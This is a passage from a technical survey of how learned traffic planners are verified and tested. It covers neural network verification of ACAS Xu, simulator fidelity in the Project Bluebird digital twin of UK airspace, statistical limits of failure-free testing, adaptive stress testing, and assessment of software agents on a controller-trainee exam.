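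Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change one network's advice. They tested neighbourhoods of different sizes around five input points. At three points, the advice stayed the same throughout the largest neighbourhood, where every input could change by up to 0.1. At another, Reluplex found a change of advice within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025. These results apply only near the chosen points. Checking all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, which Reluplex could do only for small networks.

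### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 24 regular sets.

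The 2026 competition had 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each pairing one network with one of the ten properties. Three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including the five pairs on which Reluplex had timed out. The answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, plus start-up time, on each of the first 45 questions, while Reluplex's proofs of property 1 had taken 2.7 hours on average. The newer tools ran on graphics processors, so better algorithms explain only part of the difference. Engineers who retrain an ACAS Xu network can now check it again in minutes.

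The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two repairs from the small example. It bounds each unit between straight lines, adjusts those lines to tighten the bounds, and splits any cases that remain undecided. The table shows its results on four sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
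| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The verification questions for the large classifier concern small changes to particular photographs, some to a single pixel. The vision transformers are far smaller but contain attention layers, which multiply computed values by one another, making them hard to bound with linear functions. The Flatland planner with separate departure and routing policies also has an attention layer, so it could be harder to verify than a ReLU network of the same size.

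Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, while Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

False proofs are difficult to detect. The competition organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner, and no other tool refuted any of them. ACT may be better at this task, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer set is also a weak test for false proofs because its designers had removed most questions that had counterexamples. A sensible remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require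 verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers analyse a network as if computers did exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the exact network is therefore the wrong thing to verify. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic and monitored the error, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that this monitoring guarantees soundness.

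Some programs verify the code that runs, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they do not scale well to large networks. Until they do, a proof with a wide margin is more reliable, because rounding is very unlikely to invalidate a proof that a score is at least 4 but could invalidate one that the score is at least 0.000001.

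### Following the vehicles over time

A proof of property 3 shows that the system will order a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn will prevent a collision. Proving that requires a closed-loop proof, which follows the aircraft as they move, feeds their new positions back into the networks, and repeats this until the encounter is over.

One approach, forward reachability, starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later. For example, if a train starts 80 to 120 metres from a stopping point and its controller covers half of the remaining distance in each step, the train will be 40 to 60 metres away after one step. The calculation is then repeated from the new set. If that set also includes states the system can't reach, the error carries over to the next step.

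| Step | True distance remaining | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 to 120 m | 80 to 120 m |
| 1 | 40 to 60 m | 20 to 80 m |
| 2 | 20 to 30 m | −20 to 70 m |

The bounds treat the remaining distance and the distance covered as independent, as they did with the two ReLUs. After two steps, they include an overrun of 20 metres, although every real train is still at least 20 metres short of the point. Better methods track how the quantities depend on one another, but the bounds usually remain somewhat loose, and this looseness can build up over an aircraft encounter, which can last more than a hundred steps.

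Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this build-up by working backwards. They divided all possible near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, their program:

1. calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, for the advice then in force;
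2. rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the networks on each grid point to see whether they would have given that advice;
3. discards the states where they would not, and repeats the process from the rest.

If the program gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, it has found a complete path to a near-collision. If it runs out of earlier states in every group, the rounded system is safe at the one-second intervals the model checks. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to try, so the program never has to analyse the inside of a network.

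Bak and Tran assumed easy conditions for ACAS Xu, in which the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the system's own aircraft followed all advice immediately. The program still found near-collisions within about a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original, unrounded inputs. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

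Random simulation found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters at constant vertical separation. It missed the cases that the backward search found at more extreme combinations of speeds.

The method proved the system safe in one speed range, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million groups and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But that range starts at about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the system was unsafe in the range just below it. The proof also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs. An operator could install that version, which behaves much like a large table, but its advice would be slightly worse.

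Earlier closed-loop proofs were narrower still. One, for a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, used forward reachability with both aircraft at fixed speeds and took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's program covered the same two speeds for larger networks in 61 seconds. But the forward method can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which the backward proof leaves out.

A third approach is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave, like the set a shield uses. A proof about a single step then covers any length of time, and no error builds up. The 2026 competition included 12 such questions about simulated control systems, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Three tools answered all 12, proving six and refuting six. Someone still has to find a suitable set, and describing the state of a railway takes far more than six variables.

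### Proofs for traffic planners

Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a learned planner of rail traffic, air traffic or road signals, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest railway work is probably *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), which concerns AI-based train systems rather than traffic planning.

Proving a property of a single decision may already be feasible. Deutsche Bahn's learned planner chooses the action with the highest Q value, so "the planner holds this train" means that one output exceeds all the others, much like the properties of ACAS Xu. An engineer could pick a known trouble spot, such as a passing loop, and try to prove that the network holds a train whenever an opposing train needs the last free track. The difficulty is defining the set of inputs, which must include every observation that can occur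 in that situation, with all possible speeds and positions of other trains. Ideally it would include few impossible observations, since these can produce meaningless counterexamples.

Closed-loop proofs look much harder. The longest ACAS Xu encounter that Bak and Tran describe lasted 159 seconds, or about 159 decisions for one aircraft. An average Magdeburg schedule with 41 trains would involve more than 5,000 decisions, each of which can affect later ones. A grid over the state of 41 trains would also have far too many points to check.

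The interlocking already blocks conflicting routes, so railways would benefit more from a proof that the planner avoids deadlock than from a proof that it avoids those conflicts. But a deadlock proof would have to cover many trains over many steps. An air traffic control sector with a few aircraft might be a more realistic place to start, though even with only two aircraft, Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder never turned.

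### Whether the proved property is the right one

A common objection to verification is that the properties that engineers can prove may not be the ones that matter. Results from ACAS Xu support this objection. Property 2 failed on 35 networks whose behaviour was acceptable, so it was too strict. Property 3 held on all 42 networks that Reluplex checked, but the complete system could steer an aircraft into a near-collision.

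The passing loop has the same problem. The first small network provably holds train 2 for every delay up to 8 minutes. If train 2 is the express whose delay counts three times, holding it is best only up to 5 minutes. At d = 6, holding it causes 24 weighted minutes of delay, while letting it through causes 20. The proof is still correct, but for every delay between 5 and 8 minutes it guarantees that the network chooses the worse plan.

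Operators could reply that they can supply better specifications. A dispatcher would notice at once that the property ignores the express. If w is the weight of train 2's delay, holding it is better when

(1 + w)d < 20

An engineer could use the verifier to check this rule for all weights from 1 to 3, leaving out a narrow band around the switching point where the two decisions are almost equally good. The small network would fail because its only input is d, so it must give the same answer for every weight. Developers would then know to add an input before spending time on retraining. The competition's older specification format could not express such conditions, but the version released in 2026 supports nonlinear ones.

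Better specifications can also come from a trusted reference. The ACAS Xu developers recognised the error behind property 8 because they had the original table. Railway engineers could similarly use a classical optimiser on small cases and check that the network agrees with it wherever one plan is clearly better.

This reply has limits, because staff may describe a situation using information that the network never receives, such as whether a platform is dangerously crowded. They also can't write rules for situations they don't think of. For example, none of the ten ACAS Xu properties ruled out turning back into the path of an aircraft approaching from behind. And if operators could specify the right decision in every situation, developers could program those rules directly instead of training a planner.

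But a specification can be useful without being complete. It is often easier to name an unacceptable outcome than to choose the best action, and Bak and Tran found the dangerous turns with a specification that only ruled out near-collisions. A dispatcher could just as easily state "no deadlock" or "no train held for more than an hour", but these are properties of the whole closed loop, which are the hardest to prove. For now, developers could realistically prove properties of a few decisions at known trouble spots and would have to rely on simulation for the rest.

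## How far simulation tests can be trusted

Developers have to test whatever they cannot prove about a planner, and they do most of that testing in simulation. A good result can mislead them if the simulator behaves differently from the real network, or if the planner has a fault so rare that it never appeared in the tests. Longer tests are more likely to reveal rare faults, but they do not make the simulator more accurate.

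### A digital twin of London's en route airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, has published unusually detailed evidence about its simulator. The simulator is a digital twin, meaning the developers built it from a real network's data and check it against that network's recorded traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

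The twin covers the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 basic sectors. Staff combine these according to demand, so 5 to 15 are usually active at once. The developers have records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, clearances and the agreements between neighbouring sectors.

A tester chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft repeat their recorded flights until they come under the agent's control, and the twin then simulates their motion until they leave the airspace. The agent can issue 11 kinds of clearance, such as a new heading, level or speed. A simple model of the pilot adds a delay before the aircraft responds, and testers can make this simulated pilot misinterpret an instruction. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the actual wind acting on the aircraft.

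The recordings provide realistic traffic at the sector's boundary, but recorded aircraft cannot react. If an agent hands over a flight two minutes late, the recorded traffic in the next sector continues unchanged, whereas a real controller there might have to reroute an aircraft. Tests of a single sector can therefore miss problems that an agent causes in adjacent sectors. Simulating those sectors as well would reveal more of these problems.

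### How the twin represents uncertainty

Controllers don't know an aircraft's exact weight, how quickly its crew will respond or which procedures its airline follows. The industry's standard performance model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), ignores this variation and predicts a single path for each type of aircraft in a given situation. It works out the rate of climb or descent from an energy balance. Without its corrections for air temperature and for energy spent on changing speed, the equation is

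rate of climb = (T − D)V / (mg)

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is true airspeed, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. When drag exceeds thrust, the rate is negative and the aircraft descends.

The twin keeps this equation but lets some of its terms vary from flight to flight. For a descent, these are drag and airspeed. The drag at height h is

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

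Here μ is the average drag curve for that type of aircraft, and each φ is a typical way real flights differ from it. The weights α set the size of each difference. The twin draws these weights at random for each aircraft, from a distribution that the developers fitted to past flights, so two Boeing 737s can descend at different rates after the same clearance. The energy equation rules out physically impossible paths.

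Pepper and colleagues first tested the average curves, without the random variation, on a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. The average error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23. Even so, an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,000 feet (the minimum vertical separation) from its predicted level.

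The test may also make the twin look slightly better than it is, because some of the test flights may have been in the predictor's training data. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives the training period as July to September 2019, which includes the test week.

To test the random variation, the developers compared simulated descents with real ones that they had kept out of training. They used two measures of the difference between distributions:

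- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For the time that a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent, it was 0.158. At some point, then, the share of simulated flights that had finished descending differed from the real share by about 16 percentage points.
- The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. For the same descents, it was 31.8 seconds.

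Keane and colleagues have not set a pass mark for either measure. For now, they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones.

A good score on these measures is weak evidence of accuracy on extreme flights. If the simulator replaced the slowest one in 1,000 descents with ordinary ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would change by at most 0.001, yet those might be the descents on which a planner fails. The assurance framework also requires a check that the predictor's 95% range contains the real value 95% of the time. A predictor can pass that check and still be badly wrong about the remaining one flight in 20.

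### Linking claims to evidence

Keane and colleagues organise their tests as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a broad claim to the evidence for it. Their broad claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing agents. The four parts of the argument follow the data from the radar to the agent.

| Part of the twin | What the developers check it against | Example of an error |
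|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | A clearance to descend when ready, stored as "descend now" |
| Virtual airspace | The stored data | A minimum speed treated as an exact speed |
| Trajectory predictor | Replays of recorded flights | The wrong rate of descent |
| Connection to agents | Requirements for messages, performance measures and explanations | A radar update that arrives twice or not at all |

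This order helps engineers find the source of an error. If a simulated aircraft descends too early, they can check the stored clearance and the replay before attributing the error to the predictor. In the first example, they use radar data to measure how long the crew waited, and relabel the clearance if necessary.

Each part contains narrower claims, down to ones that a single test can support. For the trajectory predictor, one chain runs as follows:

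1. The twin is accurate enough for training and testing agents.
2. Its predictor represents uncertainty accurately enough.
3. It does so for descending Boeing 737-800s.
4. The simulated and real distributions of airspeed, rate of descent and descent time are close enough.

The developers also write down the assumptions behind each step, such as the choice of these three quantities, so a critic can challenge a particular step instead of the whole argument. The last step looks weakest here because nobody has decided how close the match must be.

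Keane and colleagues present the case as unfinished, and for much of it they describe evidence they have yet to produce. The case covers only the twin's accuracy and fidelity. A safety case for operational use would also need stricter thresholds and a search for failures. They are also unsure whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately, because the two together may behave in ways that tests of each would not predict.

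### Replaying trainee exercises

The project grades its agents on exercises from the NATS training college, so the twin has to reproduce those exercises accurately. Carvell and colleagues checked this against records of 46 simulations that trainees had completed on the college's simulator. They started the twin from the same conditions, issued the trainees' clearances in the same order and compared the resulting flight paths. College instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels, or 500 feet, vertically. They considered smaller errors unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

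| Exercise | Simulations | Aircraft within tolerance | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The mean errors are tiny but a poor guide to the worst cases. Exercise 3 had the smallest mean horizontal error and the most aircraft outside the tolerance, nearly 8%. Carvell and colleagues examined each of those aircraft by hand to confirm that the error had not created or removed a conflict.

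The tolerance is also looser for pairs of aircraft than it looks. If two aircraft are each 2.5 nautical miles out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them is wrong by 5 nautical miles, the full horizontal separation minimum. An intended conflict between them could disappear while both aircraft stayed within tolerance. Checking the distances between aircraft, as well as each aircraft's position, would detect this.

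Pepper and colleagues ran a similar check on the course's 31 practice exercises, using 32 college runs of each, and found average errors well within the tolerances for every exercise. But both checks compare one simulator with another, and the college's simulator has none of the uncertainty of real flights. The results therefore show that the twin preserves the exercises' difficulty, but not that it reproduces real traffic. Carvell and colleagues also left out aircraft that received clearances the twin does not support.

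### Grid railways and microscopic ones

Flatland, the railway simulator behind the competitions described earlier, is far less realistic than the Bluebird twin because Mohanty and colleagues built it to run fast. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) describes a version in which each train runs at a constant speed on a randomly generated network.

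A microscopic railway simulator represents individual tracks, points and signals, and the forces acting on each train. Deutsche Bahn trained its learned planner in a simulator closer to this kind.

| Feature | Grid railway | Microscopic railway |
|---|---|---|
| Train position | One cell, whatever the train's length | Front and rear of the train, in metres |
| Stopping and starting | From one time step to the next | Depends on speed, weight, gradient and grip |
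| Following another train | Allowed if the next cell will be free at the next step | Allowed once the section is clear, the points are locked and the signal has changed |
| Junctions | At most two ways onward from any direction | The real track layout, with its speed limits |

These simplifications can change which decision is best. On the passing loop, suppose train 2 is a heavy freight train that loses 6 minutes if it has to stop and start again. Holding it for a train that is d minutes late then causes 2d + 6 minutes of total delay, while letting it through still causes 20. Holding is therefore better only when d is below 7, whereas in a grid where trains stop and start instantly, it is better whenever d is below 10. At d = 9, a planner trained on the grid would hold the freight train and predict 18 minutes of delay, but the real total would be 24.

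Some results from Flatland's simplified grid should apply to real railways better than others. Three trains that block a loop in the grid would also block a real one, so the grid can be used to test whether a method coordinates trains at all. But it can't reproduce the deadlock caused by a freight train too long for the loop, because every train fits into one cell. Success in Flatland is a reason to test a method in a detailed simulator, but Flatland's delay figures don't carry over to a real line.

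### How a planner exploits simulator errors

Training and optimisation both favour the plans that score best in the simulator, so they tend to select plans that the simulator overrates. The simulator errors a planner encounters are therefore not a random sample.

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that would each cause exactly 20 minutes of delay in reality, using a simulator whose estimates are wrong by random amounts of up to 2 minutes either way. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which will be about 18.4 minutes on average, so the plan looks better than it is. With 1,000 such plans, the lowest estimate will be almost exactly 18 minutes. Searching more plans lowers the simulated delay, but the real delay is still 20 minutes.

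The same effect can remove safety margins. Suppose a simulator makes every Boeing 737 descend at exactly 2,000 feet per minute. A 737 is 1,000 feet above another aircraft, and in one minute the two will come within five nautical miles of each other. A learned planner could learn to order an immediate descent, which in the simulator takes the 737 to exactly 1,000 feet below the other aircraft just in time. A real 737 that descended 566 feet per minute more slowly, which is the twin's average error, would be only 434 feet below.

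Pepper and colleagues warn that if a simulator has no random variation, many machine learning methods implicitly learn its exact paths and then perform poorly in real traffic. Random descent rates would discourage the planner from relying on that manoeuvre, because it would fail in many training runs. But random variation only protects against errors in the features that developers thought to vary. If every simulated crew obeyed its instructions, a planner could learn to depend on their obedience, however much descent rates varied.

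Classical optimisers can exploit errors in their written models in the same way. A rules-based agent is probably less prone to this because it isn't trained to maximise a simulated score. However, developers can introduce the same problem if they repeatedly adjust its rules to improve simulated results. For any planner, a final test in a different simulator, with scenarios the developers have not seen, gives a more trustworthy result.

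### What a test without failures proves

Even a perfect simulator provides limited evidence about rare failures. Suppose a planner fails at an average rate of λ times per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

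If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test without failures would have been less than 5% likely.

| Hours without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Equivalent operation of one sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 per hour | Three half-hour exercises |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 hours | 114 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |

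The first row corresponds to a Bluebird agent's assessment, which consists of three exercises. An instructor can learn a great deal from three exercises about how an agent controls traffic, but they provide almost no statistical evidence about how often it would fail in service.

To show a failure rate below one in ten million hours, developers would need about 30 million hours without a failure. If one failure occurred, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test hours, and they would need 47 million hours in total to support the same claim. They could not fix the fault and continue the count, because the repaired planner is a different program. A strict count would also restart whenever developers retrained a network, since retraining can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle correctly.

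The Bluebird twin can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so 30 million hours would take 68 years on one computer, or about eight months on 100. Making those hours independent is harder than running enough of them.

Suppose the developers have 30,000 hours of recorded traffic and produce 1,000 variants of each hour by changing the wind and the aircraft's performance, for a total of 30 million simulated hours. If failures depend only on how the traffic is arranged, all 1,000 variants of an hour will fail or succeed together. The test then contains only 30,000 independent hours, so the upper limit on the failure rate is one failure in 10,000 hours, a thousand times higher than it appears.

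Partial correlation also does damage. A common approximation for the effective number of hours is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants of each recorded hour and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants. With m = 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, 30 million hours are worth about 2.7 million. Adding more variants hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 100 for each recorded hour. New days, seasons and sectors add more information than new versions of the same day.

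### Finding failures faster

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers can save time by making difficult situations more common. Importance sampling does this and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in normal service and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability after N runs is

(1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the planner fails in run i and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q reduces the weight of failures in scenarios that the testers made artificially common.

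Suppose one flight in 10,000 climbs unusually slowly, and the planner fails on 20% of those flights and on no others. Its true failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.2, or one in 50,000, so ordinary random testing would need 50,000 flights on average to find one failure. If testers make half of the simulated flights slow climbers, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. To correct for the extra slow climbers, testers weight each failure by their real frequency divided by their frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 50,000.

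The method works well here because the testers guessed correctly where the planner would fail. If the planner also failed once on an ordinary flight, that failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. The testers would then need many more runs to find out whether the failure was a fluke.

Adaptive stress testing doesn't depend on such a guess. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the actions of other vehicles. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure, which means maximising

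p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation. Without this preference for likely disturbances, the adversary could produce useless results. For instance, it could make an aircraft suddenly turn into another one from so close that no controller could have prevented the collision.

The adversary receives three kinds of reward:

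| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A step before the end of the run | log p(xₜ given sₜ) |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus, which can be zero |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from a failure |

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so unlikely disturbances reduce the total. The distance d guides the search before it finds its first failure. For two aircraft, d can be the smallest separation between them. A railway deadlock has no such obvious measure, because trains may run normally until the last free track fills up. Testers could count the free tracks where opposing trains can still pass one another, but a poor measure would leave the adversary searching almost at random.

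Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a newer generation of on-board collision avoidance equipment that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in such tests as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The testers had no access to the software's internal state, so the adversary controlled only the seeds of the random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. An operator could test a supplier's planner the same way, without seeing its code.

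A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. This would suit a railway comparing a retrained planner with the version it already uses.

### A test on flight management software

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared these methods on a program that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan. The program, part of a commercial system then under development, does not plan traffic. The researchers counted a failure when a turn's predicted length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Most tests used random flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with varying waypoints and winds. One test instead sampled routes from a navigation database, the developers' usual source of test cases. Each method had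 5,000 runs.

| Method | Runs with a failure | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Ordinary random sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The cross-entropy method is a form of importance sampling that repeatedly shifts the test distribution towards the most promising scenarios so far. It found more failures than ordinary sampling, but they were so unlikely under the original distribution that, after reweighting, they would add practically nothing to an estimate of the failure rate. Finding many failures therefore doesn't mean the estimate is good.

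The 4,394 failures came from an adversary designed to make the software fail, so they do not mean that the software fails 88% of the time. The count is also higher than the number of separate faults, because once the search finds a failure, it keeps returning to similar cases to look for a more likely version. Many failures in the study came from two identical waypoints in a row.

Stress testing found failures that the other methods missed, caused by waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one case, two waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles beyond its intended end. Moss and colleagues also report that the failures stress testing found were around ten times as likely as those from ordinary sampling. This ratio is unreliable because their formula for it doesn't seem to match their figures.

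The measured failure rate depends on which flight plans are tested. None of the 5,000 random routes from the database produced a failure, which by the 3/n rule puts the failure rate on such routes below about 0.06%. Ordinary sampling of artificial flight plans gave a rate of 0.1%. The fault might therefore never appear if crews flew only routes from the database, but it might if they could enter their own waypoints. Moss and colleagues add that engineers would have to simulate the complete flight management system to find out how much these failures matter in flight.

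### Hazards missing from the scenario model

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that searches of this kind generally cannot prove that a system has no failures. An adversary may find nothing because it had too little time or a poor measure of distance. A more basic problem is that the scenario model may leave out a hazard. The hazard's probability p(x) in the model is then zero, so ordinary sampling never produces it, stress testing cannot select it, and importance sampling gives it no weight.

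Suppose a hazard that is missing from the simulation occurs once in 100,000 hours of real operation, and the planner fails half the time when it does. That hazard alone would cause five failures per million hours, 50 times the target of one failure per ten million hours. The planner could still complete 30 million or even 30 billion simulated hours without a failure.

The Bluebird developers report that their model does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances, and that it represents the busy lower airspace around London only in simplified form. Keane and colleagues also exclude emergency, military and police aircraft from the data. Testers have to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace incursions by hand. The project uses large language models to generate extra scenarios from written requests. This makes it easier to produce many traffic patterns, but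 someone still has to think to request the unusual ones.

A model can also include a hazard but assign it the wrong probability. Suppose two sets of points each fail once in 1,000 hours. If the model treats the failures as independent, both will fail in the same hour once in a million hours. But if a storm disables both once in 10,000 hours, the combination is about 100 times more common than the model implies. Importance sampling would then underestimate its contribution by the same factor, and stress testing would rank it far too low. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, so testers using their method would have to include the storm in the simulated state.

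Incident reports and interviews with dispatchers, signallers and controllers can reveal hazards that developers would not think of. Some of these will be hard to simulate, such as those that arise when signalling fails and railway staff follow special procedures.

As another safeguard for live use, Keane and colleagues propose monitoring whether traffic stays within the range of conditions the twin covers and warning agents when it does not. This should work for an unfamiliar aircraft type or extreme wind, but less well for a radio failure, because the aircraft's position and speed can look normal until it fails to follow an instruction. Shadow running, in which a planner receives live data but its decisions have no effect, can expose such gaps, though it cannot run faster than real time.

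## Examining software agents as trainee air traffic controllers

Experts can use a simulator to watch a planner at work and judge whether it controls traffic properly, as well as to count its failures. Air traffic control colleges already assess trainees this way. In January 2026, Project Bluebird published Machine Basic Training, a version of a NATS trainee exam that software can take. Carvell and colleagues designed it because they think academic research simplifies the controller's job too much for its results to apply in practice. They have examined two agents, the rules-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon, neither of which is learned.

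### From a regulated course to a software exam

Every new NATS trainee takes the Area Basic course, which lasts five months and combines classroom teaching with about 30 simulator exercises. The trainee controls a fictional sector called Medway by voice, and a staff member plays the pilots. UK regulation sets the course's legal requirements, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) groups them by type of controller, and an internal NATS document matches each objective to a method of teaching and assessment. The college assesses 39 of these objectives in practical exercises and the rest, such as aviation law, in written and oral exams.

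Over 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which parts of the practical assessment software could reasonably take.

| Competency | What a trainee has to show | In the software exam |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeps aircraft apart by a method that stays safe without further instructions | Yes |
| Controlling | Gives accurate turns and timely climbs and descents that suit each aircraft | Yes |
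| Planning | Foresees conflicts and plans for the sector as a whole | Yes |
| Coordination | Hands each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level | Yes, but with agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication | Uses correct phrases and manages the radio frequency | No |
| Human factors | Has a good attitude to training and recovers from mistakes | No |

The exclusions make the job easier. An agent sends its clearances as data, and the simulator accepts several at once, whereas a real radio frequency carries one message at a time. The agent doesn't have to check read-backs or negotiate with a neighbouring sector to solve a conflict, and testers can switch off the wind if the agent can't handle it. An agent's pass would therefore cover less than a trainee's, which is only an early step towards a licence.

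### Exercises and grades

Developers can run the 30 or so practice exercises as often as they like. The exam uses three others, which the college keeps hidden from agents and trainees alike. An instructor watches each half-hour run, writes a report and gives every competency one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully achieved | No reservations |
| Mostly achieved | Some minor errors |
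| Partly achieved | Significant errors and cause for concern |
| Not achieved | Major errors or a lack of technique |

A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The candidate must be satisfactory in all of them. There is no fixed pass mark, so the written reasons matter more than the grades. The assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved" and is unlikely to fail a candidate for one small slip, but may do so if the same error recurs.

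Keeping the exercises hidden stops developers from tuning an agent to them. That protection is weaker when an agent retakes the exam, because the developers have read detailed reports on its first attempt. Carvell and colleagues do not state whether Hawk's second exam used the same three exercises as its first.

### How far instructors agree

A grade is poor evidence if another instructor would have given a different one. To measure how much instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently.

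One of their measures, Spearman's rho, compares the order in which two instructors rank the same runs. If no runs tie, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a run and n is the number of runs. It equals 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 3, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 0.6. The two instructors agree on which three runs were better but disagree on the order within each group. The mean for the real instructors was 0.59, so this is roughly how well a typical pair agreed.

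Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64, with 1 again meaning identical orders. If seven instructors ranked the runs at random, W would average 1/7, or about 0.14, so 0.64 is well above chance. Carvell and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the scores many times, which gave clearly lower values. But W is hardly separate evidence from the mean rho, which equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1) for m instructors. Here, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58.

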